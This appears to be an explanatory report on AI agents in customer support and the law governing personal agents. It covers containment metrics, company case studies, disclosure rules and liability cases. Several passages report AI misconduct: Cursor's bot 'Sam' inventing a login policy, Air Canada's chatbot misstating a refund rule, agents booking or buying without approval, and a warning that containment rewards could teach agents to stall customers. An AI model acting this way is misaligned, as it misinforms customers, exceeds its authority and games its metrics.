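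Disclosure may explain part of the conflict. But both studies measure whether people do what a caller wants. A borrower may find an AI caller easy to ignore and still be content with it, so these results are weak evidence of whether customers accept AI support.

### Why people avoid a bot that may pass them on

Customers must get through many support agents before they can reach a person. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Dada and Hathaway, 2025) tested when people would use such a chatbot, in online experiments where participants' pay depended on their decisions. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but less than they would have if they had cared only about saving time.

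The rule for saving time is simple. Suppose the chatbot takes t minutes and solves the problem with probability p, and reaching and talking to a person takes T minutes. Trying the chatbot first takes t + (1 − p)T minutes on average, so it saves time whenever

t < p × T

In a hypothetical case where the chatbot takes 2 minutes and a person takes 8, trying the chatbot first saves time on average if it solves more than a quarter of such problems. If it solves 60%, the average time is 5.2 minutes instead of 8.

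Participants often avoided the chatbot even when it was the better choice on average. The published version of the paper, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, calls this gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to start with a stage that may fail and pass them on to an expert. It can occur even when the first stage isn't a machine, but a dislike of algorithms can make it stronger.

Outside the laboratory, avoiding the chatbot may be more sensible than the simple rule implies. Customers who fail with it often have to explain everything again, and only 15% of consumers in Twilio's survey had experienced a seamless handover to a person. If the repetition adds 3 minutes, the average time rises to 6.4 minutes, and the chatbot must solve 45% of problems to be worth trying, up from 25%. The worst case also rises to 13 minutes, and a customer who can't spare that long may still prefer the option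 that always takes 8 minutes.

Customers also have to guess p, which varies with the kind of problem. RetailWire's *Will Chatbots Ever Drive Customer Service Interactions?* (2023) reported that only 17% of customers who used a chatbot at some stage of a billing dispute got the dispute resolved. At that rate, trying the chatbot first in the example would take longer on average than going straight to a person, even if customers never had to repeat themselves. Chatbots have improved since 2023, but customers who learned to avoid them then can't know by how much without trying one.

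Kagan and colleagues found that participants used the chatbot less when more depended on the outcome, and less when the experiment made the difference between a human and an algorithm more realistic. The same person may therefore accept an agent for a delivery date but refuse one for a cancelled flight, and a survey about "customer service" in general averages these two responses.

The length of the wait matters too, and sometimes the alternative to AI is no service at all. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment with 44,614 consumers who contacted an online shopping platform before buying. Some reached an AI agent, and the others got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. Sales were 16.3% higher with the agent and ratings were no lower, according to Tannenbaum's summary. Many small sellers on the platform can't afford staff who answer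 at once in several languages, so for their customers the realistic comparison is between AI and no service.

People are more willing to try the AI when they can easily switch to a person. When Gartner asked customers who refused to deal with AI what might change their minds, the most common answer was the ability to switch to a human. In Execs In The Know's *Why Transparency is a Good AI CX Strategy*, unnamed managers report that most customers stay with the AI even when they are told at the start what it is and can leave immediately. This is weak evidence because these managers chose to use such systems and gave no counts, but it agrees with Jabarian and Henkel's finding that only a few applicants left.

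Kagan and colleagues suggest giving customers faster access to a person after the chatbot has failed. In the example, if these customers go to the front of the queue, don't have to repeat themselves and need only 4 minutes with a person instead of 8, trying the chatbot first takes at most 6 minutes. Going directly to a person takes 8, so even a cautious customer has no reason to avoid the chatbot. But unless the company adds staff, everyone who rings directly waits longer, including people who can't use a chatbot.

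## What happened when companies put AI on the support line?

Companies that put an AI agent on the support line usually publish how many conversations it handled, how many employees it would take to do the same work, and how much money it saved. Most of these figures come from the company or the firm that sold it the software. It is harder to find out whether customers got their refunds, partly because of how companies count successful calls.

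### How a failed call can count as a success

The containment rate is the share of calls that end without the caller reaching a human. A high rate means less work for staff, but calls where the caller gives up also count as successes.

Suppose 100 people call and 70 never reach a human, so the containment rate is 70%. Fifteen of the 70 gave up. Another ten thought the agent had solved their problem, found out it hadn't, and called again. The agent therefore solved at most 45 problems in the first 100 calls. The second calls needn't lower the containment rate, because the company counts them as new calls. If seven of those ten callers don't reach a human the second time either, the agent has contained 77 of 110 calls, which is still 70%.

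If a call costs the company $6 when staff take it and $1 when the agent does, the 100 calls would cost $600 without the agent. They cost $280 if the agent answers all 100 and passes 30 to staff. If the ten repeat callers all go through the agent to staff, that adds $70, so the company still saves $250. Of this, $90 comes from the 15 people who gave up, since each would have cost another $6 by insisting on a human.

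Those failures cost the company money only if customers leave. If five of the 15 leave, and each would have brought in more than $50 in profit, the company loses more than it saved. An online shop could easily lose that much, but a water company whose customers have no other supplier could not.

Human support lines also lose callers, mostly while they wait. If staff solve nine out of ten problems that reach them, they solve 27 of the 30 that the agent passes on. Added to the 45 the agent solves itself, that makes 72 out of 100 solved on the first call. Staff who answered all 100 callers immediately would have solved 90. But if the old queue was so long that 20 people hung up, staff would have solved 72 of the remaining 80, and callers as a group are no worse off with the agent. To tell which of these happened, a company needs to know how many callers it was losing before, as well as its containment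 rate.

*AI Agents should not be used as customer service*, an opinion post by an AI researcher on Bucknell University's website, warns that a company could train its agent to frustrate people. Rewarding a model for closing cases without human help also rewards it for stalling, so it may learn to repeat itself or ask for documents the customer has already sent. The post proposes rewarding solved problems or fewer later complaints instead. It gives no evidence that any company has trained an agent to stall, and its author concedes that companies' actual targets are unclear. But a company can end up with an agent that stalls without training it to. A manager who tries two versions and keeps the one that passes fewer cases to staff may be choosing the one that makes staff harder to reach.

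### Klarna

The best-known favourable figures come from Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later. In early 2024 it began using an assistant built on OpenAI's models to answer support chats. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a page about its customer, reports that the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's support chats. It also reports that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, that they were as satisfied as with human staff, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. The assistant was available day and night in 23 markets and more than 35 languages.

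The most believable benefits are night service and support in more languages. A customer who writes at three in the morning, in a language nobody on duty speaks, gains even from an agent that can answer only simple questions, because otherwise they would have to wait.

Klarna's figure for repeat enquiries is more informative than a containment rate because it includes customers whose problem came back. It still leaves out those who gave up, and it may partly reflect which questions the assistant was given. Suppose staff used to handle everything, and 9% of customers with easy questions and 18% of those with hard ones got in touch again. If two-thirds of questions were easy, the average was 12%. An assistant that takes over the easy questions and does no better than the staff will have a repeat rate of 9%, a quarter below the old average. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski,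 has said that the assistant answers the easy questions, according to the trade news site CX Dive.

Alibaba's trial avoided this problem by comparing chats of the same kind. Its agent reduced the time taken by only about 17%, but repeat contacts did not measurably rise. This supports Klarna's claim that AI can save time without leaving more problems unsolved.

Klarna's later figures are hard to compare with the first ones.

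| Period | Workload | Employees' work it equals | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month, early 2024 | 2.3 million conversations | 700 | $40 million expected for 2024 |
| Stock market filing, for 2024 | | More than 800 | $39 million |
| About a year after launch | 1.3 million "errands" a month | About 800 | |
| November 2025 | | 853 | $60 million |

*All figures come from Klarna or its chief executive, as reported by OpenAI, The Information, Big Technology and CX Dive.*

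In the first month, one employee's work equalled about 3,300 conversations, but a year later it equalled about 1,600 errands. An errand may take several conversations, or the assistant may have been handling harder questions by then. So the rise from the equivalent of 700 employees to 853 doesn't show how much more the assistant was doing.

The Information called the savings in the filing "pitifully small". They come to a little under $49,000 for each of the 800 employees, a believable yearly cost for a support worker. The savings are therefore consistent with Klarna's claim about staffing, though modest for a company that had talked so much about saving money with AI.

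In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to reach a real person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) describes a pilot in which support workers log in from home when they want to work, like Uber drivers. The pilot began with two people, and Klarna hoped to expand it and eventually replace the few thousand human agents it was hiring through outside firms.

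Klarna kept using the assistant, though many people took the new recruitment as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from these freelancers, was still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the headlines were wrong. The assistant still handled two-thirds of chats and could now explain to customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it couldn't do at first. The new recruits were to handle more demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced.

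His remark about lower quality is hard to reconcile with Klarna's claim that customers were equally satisfied with the assistant. Both could be true if most questions were simple and quality fell mainly on the hard ones. Klarna may also have been using old data at the time. A spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since launch and repeat issues had fallen by 25%. A drop from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%, so these figures look like the first month's results repeated more than a year later.

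By November 2025 Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, which appears to be Klarna's latest figure for its support line. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. On 17 November 2026 the company also gave some early users a personal agent that helps with shopping, bookings and returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*. If it catches on, other companies' support staff may have to deal with Klarna's agent.

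### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot on its enquiries line. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this because its members reported that call volumes were rising. Both could be right if the bot took 2,000 calls a week while the total grew by more than that.

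Even the bank's own figure hardly justifies cutting 45 jobs. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours. That is a week's work for nine people on 38 hours each, or perhaps a dozen allowing for breaks and quiet spells. Each call would have had to take around 50 minutes to fill 45 jobs, unless those employees also did other work that the bank no longer needed.

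The union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts. It told Information Age that its decision had been an "error". In a statement to the HR magazine HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*), it said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank apologised and let the employees choose between keeping their jobs, moving to another post and leaving. It also began reviewing its internal processes, The Market Online reported.

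The union's national secretary, Julia Angrisano, called the decision a massive win for workers but warned that "this is no victory lap" (American Banker, *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank misjudged how many people it needed, but the case does not show whether the bot gave wrong answers or whether customers disliked it, because neither side published figures on that.

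### Salesforce

Salesforce, an American company that sells software for managing customer relations, made a far larger cut. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 with the help of Agentforce, its platform for AI agents. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* reports that this took about eight months. Benioff was also advertising Agentforce, which Salesforce sells to other companies.

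Benioff said the AI had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. That comes to 375 for each of the 4,000 jobs, or about two per working day over eight months. Problems with business software take longer to solve than questions about a late payment, but two a day still seems too few to account for a full-time job. Salesforce may have had other reasons for part of the cut, or found other ways to reduce the work. Benioff also spoke of "rebalancing headcount", so it is unclear how many of the 4,000 lost their jobs and how many moved to other posts. Salesforce never formally confirmed the number, according to AlgeriaTech.

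Salesforce cut more jobs in 2026, mostly outside support. Outlook Business' *Salesforce Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs in A Month, Rejig Hits Agentforce Team* reports that the February round affected marketing, product management, data analytics and Agentforce itself, while the company raised its sales and profit forecasts because of strong demand for its AI products. In August it cut another 133 jobs, many held by engineers. These cuts and forecasts don't show whether Salesforce's customers now get better or worse support.

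SightsIn Plus reported that senior Salesforce executives had lost some confidence in language models, which drifted off task and failed to follow complex instructions. It said the company was therefore moving towards "deterministic" automation, in which fixed rules decide more of the steps. The report gives the cut in support staff as both 4,000 and nearly 4,500, so we should treat its details with caution. If the report is right, Salesforce responded to unreliable answers by restricting the software, whereas Klarna recruited people.

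### Gartner's forecast that companies will rehire

In February 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire staff "to perform similar functions, but under different job titles". Critics have quoted this as a sign that AI support is failing. The Bucknell post presents the prediction as hopeful and says that half of the companies that laid off service staff "will be forced to rehire".

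Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, and only 20% had reduced their staff because of AI. If half of these companies rehire, as predicted, that is about one company in ten. Most leaders said their staff numbers were steady even though they served more customers. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross said that broader economic conditions as well as automation had influenced most recent cuts. Companies that cut jobs partly for economic reasons may rehire when business improves, however well their AI works.

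It will also be easy for the forecast to come true, because Gartner's announcement sets no minimum for rehiring. A company that cut 1,000 jobs and later hired ten people would seem to count. Observers could easily disagree about which companies have rehired, because the new jobs would have different titles. Gartner did not publish a calculation for the 50% figure with the forecast, and the deadline has not yet passed.

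People also confuse this forecast with an older one. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations that expected to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. That forecast covers planned cuts, not cuts already made. Commonwealth Bank's case resembles it, although 45 jobs are hardly a significant share of a large bank's staff. Klarna's case is closer to the newer forecast, because the company reduced its staff and then recruited freelancers for what it described as a new kind of role.

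In a third forecast, from March 2026, Gartner (2026) expects more than half of customer service organisations to double their spending on technology by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. It warns that companies that cut too quickly risk "expensive rollbacks". Gartner sells advice to the managers who make these decisions, so it benefits when the decisions seem difficult.

### Ordering food by voice

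Taking a fast-food order is easier than most support work. The menu is short, the customer knows what they want, both sides discover a mistake within minutes, and an employee is a few metres away at the window.

Taco Bell, an American chain owned by Yum Brands, had voice AI in more than 100 drive-throughs in 13 states when it announced a wider roll-out, according to Restaurant Business' *Taco Bell is expanding drive-thru AI to hundreds of restaurants*. In March 2025, Yum began developing its own system with the chip maker Nvidia, and about 500 restaurants received it. Restaurant Dive writes that the roll-out "hasn't been entirely smooth". That August, videos of failed orders spread online, including one in which a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, which an employee would have recognised as a joke.

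Taco Bell kept using the technology, and in July 2026 it extended its agreement with Omilia, a voice AI company it had worked with since 2023. *Taco Bell expands use of Omilia voice AI in US drive-throughs* (Ellichipuram, 2026) reports that Omilia's system had reached more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. We can't read this as growth from 500 to 890, because the two numbers describe different systems.

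Taco Bell's digital chief, Dane Mathews, said that the technology frees employees to look after customers, according to Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*. The company would be unlikely to keep adding the system to restaurants if it lost many orders, so the expansion is some evidence that it works well enough for Taco Bell. To judge how well it works for customers, we would need to know how often they had to repeat themselves, drove away or got the wrong food.

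Adoption is even weaker evidence among small restaurants, because some may get the software on generous terms. Selvam (2026), in *An AI-Powered Ninja Turtle Call Bot Leaves a Pizzeria Shell Shocked*, quotes no restaurant owner by name in favour of AI, but one told him anonymously that an AI company's offer was impossible to refuse because the company would cover the restaurant's operating costs for six months.

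Selvam's main story is about Cowabunga! Pizza Pies in Chicago, where a bot imitating Michelangelo from the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles answered the phone. In September 2026 a customer who was wary of giving card details to a bot left a one-star Google review, complaining of having to talk to "the most grating AI ninja turtle you could imagine". The restaurant replied, "Cool story, bro! Welcome to the future!" and invited the customer to come in and deal with a person. The exchange spread on social media, and many bad reviews followed.

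Many of those reviewers had probably never rung the restaurant, so we can't judge from the reviews how well the bot took orders. They may have been reacting to the reply as much as to the bot. The original complaint is more useful because it covers two separate problems, the bot's voice and the worry about card details. A plainer voice would have fixed the first, in line with the experiment in which people preferred a service bot that kept to business. Customers worried about their card details would still have needed another way to pay or a person to talk to.

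### Cursor and the policy that didn't exist

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", who said this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email described the limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

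Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI agent. Programmers often use several machines, so the rule would have made the product much less useful to them. The user posted the answer on the forums Reddit and Hacker News, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Fortune described "a wave of cancellations", while AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* says only that the incident reportedly led to some, and neither gives a number. A Cursor employee replied on Reddit about three hours later that customers could use several machines and that the answer had come from a support bot.

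The invented policy did more damage than the fault itself. Customers might have put up with a bug for a few days, but they had no reason to wait for the company to fix something it had apparently done on purpose. The name "Sam" also made the answer more believable, because it looked like the word of an employee. (The next section covers a similar case at Air Canada, which ended in a ruling against the airline.)

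A support worker who had never heard of the policy would probably have asked a colleague or passed the complaint to the engineers. Sam answered immediately and confidently without involving anyone else, so the email counted as a success under the containment measure until the customer published it.

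## Must an agent say it is an AI, and who answers for its mistakes?

"Sam" at Cursor wrote to a customer who couldn't have known that Sam was a machine, and the company then had to decide whether to stand by what Sam had written. Personal agents raise the same two legal questions, whether an agent must say it is an AI and who answers for its mistakes, but here the consumer uses the machine to contact a company. Legislators wrote most of the existing rules for companies that use machines to deal with consumers, so many of them don't apply to personal agents, and some that do may make the user responsible instead of the provider.

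### Disclosure in the United States

California's bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity, but only if the aim is also to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

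An agent that phones a restaurant in Los Angeles and never mentions that it is an AI probably doesn't break this law. The California Legislature's *AB 410* defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application, and an ordinary phone call is none of these. The restaurant's lawyer could reply that the agent is itself a digital application, but the restaurant would still have to show that the caller deceived it about the content of the call, which was a genuine request for a table.

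AB 410 would have widened the law. According to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs*, the bill would have required disclosure from anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously with another person, which sounds much more like a restaurant call. A committee of the California Legislature held the bill back on 29 August 2025. A newer law, the California Legislature's *AB 1609* (2026), covers companies' customer service chatbots, and the governor approved it on 28 September 2026. Unless it sets its own date, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the default for Californian statutes.

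Since 24 September 2025, a business in Maine that uses a chatbot with consumers has had to disclose that it isn't human if a reasonable consumer couldn't tell, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025). The law doesn't require proof that the business intended to deceive. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* adds that the business can choose when to disclose this and how often to repeat it. A Maine restaurant with an AI receptionist that sounds human must therefore tell diners who call that it isn't human. But if a diner's own AI agent calls and a human host answers, the law appears to require no disclosure, because the host isn't a consumer.

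Utah requires a business's AI to identify itself when a consumer clearly asks. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that state laws differ in which commercial situations they cover and in when and how a company must disclose. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts 11 states with laws on AI systems designed to interact with consumers by June 2026, but leaves out Maine and Utah. A personal agent also interacts with a consumer, but that consumer is its user, who already knows it is an AI.

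### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This protects anyone who answers the phone, including an employee at work. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later but did not postpone this duty. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark artificial sound, images and text in a form that software can detect. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

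In July, the European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines that mention agents making bookings. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. On the phone, it should say this at the start of the call, because a distinctive tone alone isn't enough and the word "assistant" is too vague. It must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The exception for obvious cases is meant for situations where an average person would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI.

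An agent that phones a restaurant in Lyon should therefore open with something like "I'm an AI calling for Claire Martin." The agent that rang Bouchon Racine, Dave Strauss's restaurant in London, identified itself only after he asked. That would be too late under Article 50 of the AI Act, but the Act doesn't apply in London.

The duty to disclose that an agent is an AI falls on the provider, so a regulator would fine the company that makes the agent, not Claire Martin. Free and open-source agents aren't exempt. If the restaurant's own AI answers the phone and no person is listening, the agent has nobody to inform.

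It is debatable whether an agent must name its user. Article 50 requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Act doesn't contain the word "agent", and the Commission considered adding rules on agents through the Omnibus but decided against it, as Conventus Law points out in a comparison with the draft guidelines. On a strict reading, an agent that discloses that it is an AI but withholds the user's name has complied. The Commission argues that the recipient needs to know who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences, but its guidelines don't bind the courts, which will make the final decision. The question hardly matters for a restaurant booking, which needs a name anyway, but a user whose agent phones twenty repair firms for quotes may not want to give them all a name.

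### American rules on artificial voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls made with "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress was concerned about machines that played recorded advertisements. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the Act. The ruling has no exception for an agent that makes a single call for one customer.

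Whether the agent needs consent depends largely on the number it dials. The Act requires consent for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones, homes and a few special lines, such as emergency numbers and hospital rooms. It doesn't require consent for calls to a restaurant's ordinary landline.

An owner's mobile is on the list even if the owner uses it only for work. The caller then needs the owner's "prior express consent", and each unlawful call can cost $500 in damages, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. If five of the twenty repair firms answer on mobiles and none has consented, the five calls could cost $2,500 to $7,500, many times the price of the repair.

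A plumber who advertises a mobile number may already have consented to calls from AI agents. The FCC said in 1992 that people who knowingly give out their number have invited calls to it unless they say otherwise, which would cover an agent asking about a leaking tap. The plumber could answer that the invitation was to customers and not to artificial voices, which the Act restricts. Courts can choose either reading, because the Supreme Court held in 2025, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, that trial judges don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. For the same reason, they don't have to follow the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices. A plumber who tells an agent never to ring again has a stronger case against a second call from the same source.

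It is also uncertain who would have to pay. In 2015 the FCC considered apps that sent text messages inviting people to join. It held that the user was the caller if they chose the recipients and decided to send the message, but that the company was the caller if its app messaged the user's contacts automatically. By that test, a user who asks an agent to ring a particular restaurant is probably the caller. If the user only asks for a cheap repair and the agent picks twenty firms to ring, the agent's provider looks more like the caller.

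Another FCC rule requires artificial-voice messages to state at the beginning who is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number during or after the message. Its wording also covers calls to landlines. A provider could argue that a two-way conversation isn't a "message". The rule doesn't require the caller to mention AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed adding that requirement, with a definition of AI-generated calls broad enough to include those from personal agents, but it does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

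Some states have stricter rules on automated calls. In California, when an automatic dialling and announcing device places a call, a person must introduce it in a natural voice and ask whether the recipient consents to hear the recording, according to a state Assembly committee analysis. Minnesota has a similar rule. Both rules concern recordings, so a provider can argue that they don't cover an agent that composes its replies during the call. Google seems to judge the risk differently in the two states, since its agent calls businesses in California but not in Minnesota.

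| Rule | Must an agent that phones a restaurant say it is an AI? |
|---|---|
| California's bot law | Probably not |
| Maine's chatbot law | Apparently not; it protects consumers |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, at the start, since 2 August 2026 |
| FCC rules in force | No, but on their wording it must say who is responsible for the call |
| FCC proposal of August 2024 | Yes, if adopted |

### How a machine can bind its user

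If an AI agent books a table with a cancellation fee, has its user agreed to the fee? The law of agency answers this for human helpers. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the legal definition of agency, in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, may act for them and under their control, and the agent's actions then change the principal's legal relations with third parties. A diner who sends a friend to book a table has to honour the booking. Under the rule of apparent authority, the diner may have to honour it even if the friend exceeded their instructions, provided the diner's own conduct gave the restaurant good reason to think the friend had permission.

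An agent in this legal sense must be a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an AI's booking binds the user much as a letter from the user's printer would. Other lawyers would treat AI agents like human ones and ask what the user had authorised, which gives the user a defence when the agent acts on its own initiative. Desai and Riedl consider neither approach sufficient. Penalties and incentives discipline human agents but not software, so the two would use agency law to specify the harms that engineers should prevent. For example, engineers can limit an agent's authority through the interfaces it uses to reach other systems. Its training should also include a duty of loyalty to the user, which Desai and Riedl find missing from current practice.

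The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, removes some of the doubt about electronic transactions. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what they did or read the terms, and a program can also form one with a person. New York has its own statute on electronic signatures, and a federal law of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent took part. The federal law applies to such a contract only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it is supposed to bind, so the question of authority remains.

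The uniform act also lets a person who makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it.

This rule fits a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website better than it fits someone whose personal agent makes the mistake. When OpenAI's Operator bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs without approval, Operator, not Fowler, made the error in dealing with Instacart's software. A court could treat the tool's error as its user's, or hold that the rule protects only people who make the error themselves. Most shops would win under either reading if they show a summary of the order before payment, because that gives the buyer or the agent a chance to correct it.

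A user can also invoke the ordinary law of mistake, under which a contract is usually voidable when one side made a serious mistake and the other had reason to know of it. Desai and Riedl cite a worry among legal scholars that an agent might order a thousand pizzas. A pizzeria that gets such an order from a private flat should suspect an error and ring back before cooking. But a restaurant has no reason to doubt a booking for five, even if the user wanted a table for two.

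A Singapore case shows how strict courts can be when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed them. The Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. It considered what the programmer of the winning side's software had known or believed when writing it, and found that the programmer had not known of such a mistake. That test suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model because the developer can't foresee the particular deal it will make.

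### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt looked for flights on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrote that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640, applied for the refund in time and sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and asked for the price difference of about C$880.

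Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site.

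Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care but had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The chatbot's statement was false, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The airline pointed to the link, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not.

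In February 2024 the tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. Lawyers cite the decision often despite the small award, but it doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy of them.

A company might try to avoid the same result by warning customers above the chat window that answers may be wrong. One reading is that a customer who has seen the warning can't reasonably rely on the answer. Another, following Rivers's reasoning, is that a company that invites customers to ask a chatbot about the company's rules can't expect them to check every reply elsewhere. A small notice probably wouldn't have helped Air Canada much, because the airline lost even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page.

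Moffatt's case against Air Canada supports holding companies to what their support agents tell customers. It offers much less guidance on personal agents, because Moffatt relied on the airline's own chatbot, while a restaurant that takes a call from Muse is relying on a stranger's agent.

### Who bears the $200 restaurant fee?

The man in Los Angeles said that Instinct had booked a table without his authorisation and that he then had to pay $200. His case is a good test of these rules, assuming that his account is accurate and that California law applies.

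The restaurant would argue that the booking came in the man's name, from a program he had connected to his accounts, and that the uniform act allows such a program to form a contract without anyone reviewing it. The man would answer that the act covers how a contract can form but doesn't settle whether he had authorised this one. The restaurant wins if the court regards Instinct as his tool, but if the court applies the rules for human agents, he has a real defence because he never asked for the table. The restaurant could still rely on apparent authority, but it would have to show that the man himself had done something that made the booking look authorised, such as giving the agent his card.

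Even if the booking binds him, the fee must be valid. The restaurant must have shown it before the booking was final. California courts also enforce a preset charge against a consumer only when the real loss would be very hard to determine in advance. The loss from an empty table probably meets that test, since nobody knows what the guests would have ordered. But a $200 fee would be hard to defend for two people at a restaurant where dinner costs $40 each.

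He could also dispute the charge with his bank. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, but use isn't unauthorised if whoever used the card had apparent authority. Courts have often found such authority when a cardholder willingly gave the card to somebody who then spent too much, and a bank could argue that the same applies to an agent.

His claim against Instinct's maker may be weaker than it looks. The agent made a booking he hadn't asked for, and an employer could hold an employee responsible for doing the same. But the company's terms let the agent make commitments for him, and the company would argue that this covers the booking. He would take the terms to cover only errands he had requested, which is the more natural reading for anyone who signs up for an assistant. Providers' terms also commonly limit what a customer can recover, and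 few people will go to court over $200.

| Outcome | User | Instinct's maker | Restaurant or bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booking binds the user and the fee is valid | $200 | | |
| The same, but the user recovers the fee from the maker | | $200 | |
| The court finds no authority, or the fee is invalid | | | $200 |
| The bank accepts that the card use was unauthorised | Up to $50 | | At least $150 |

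*Who ends up bearing the $200, leaving out legal costs.*

The first outcome is the most likely in practice, because the restaurant already has the money and the user has to act to get it back. But it does little to prevent the next mistake. The maker could protect all its users by adding a confirmation step for bookings with a fee, but it has little financial reason to do so while users pay the fees.

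### Amazon v. Perplexity

Shops and agent makers are also fighting over whether an agent may use a website whose owner objects. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order a week later, just before it would have taken effect (Digital Commerce 360, 2026), and set it aside on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking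 Decision* (2026).

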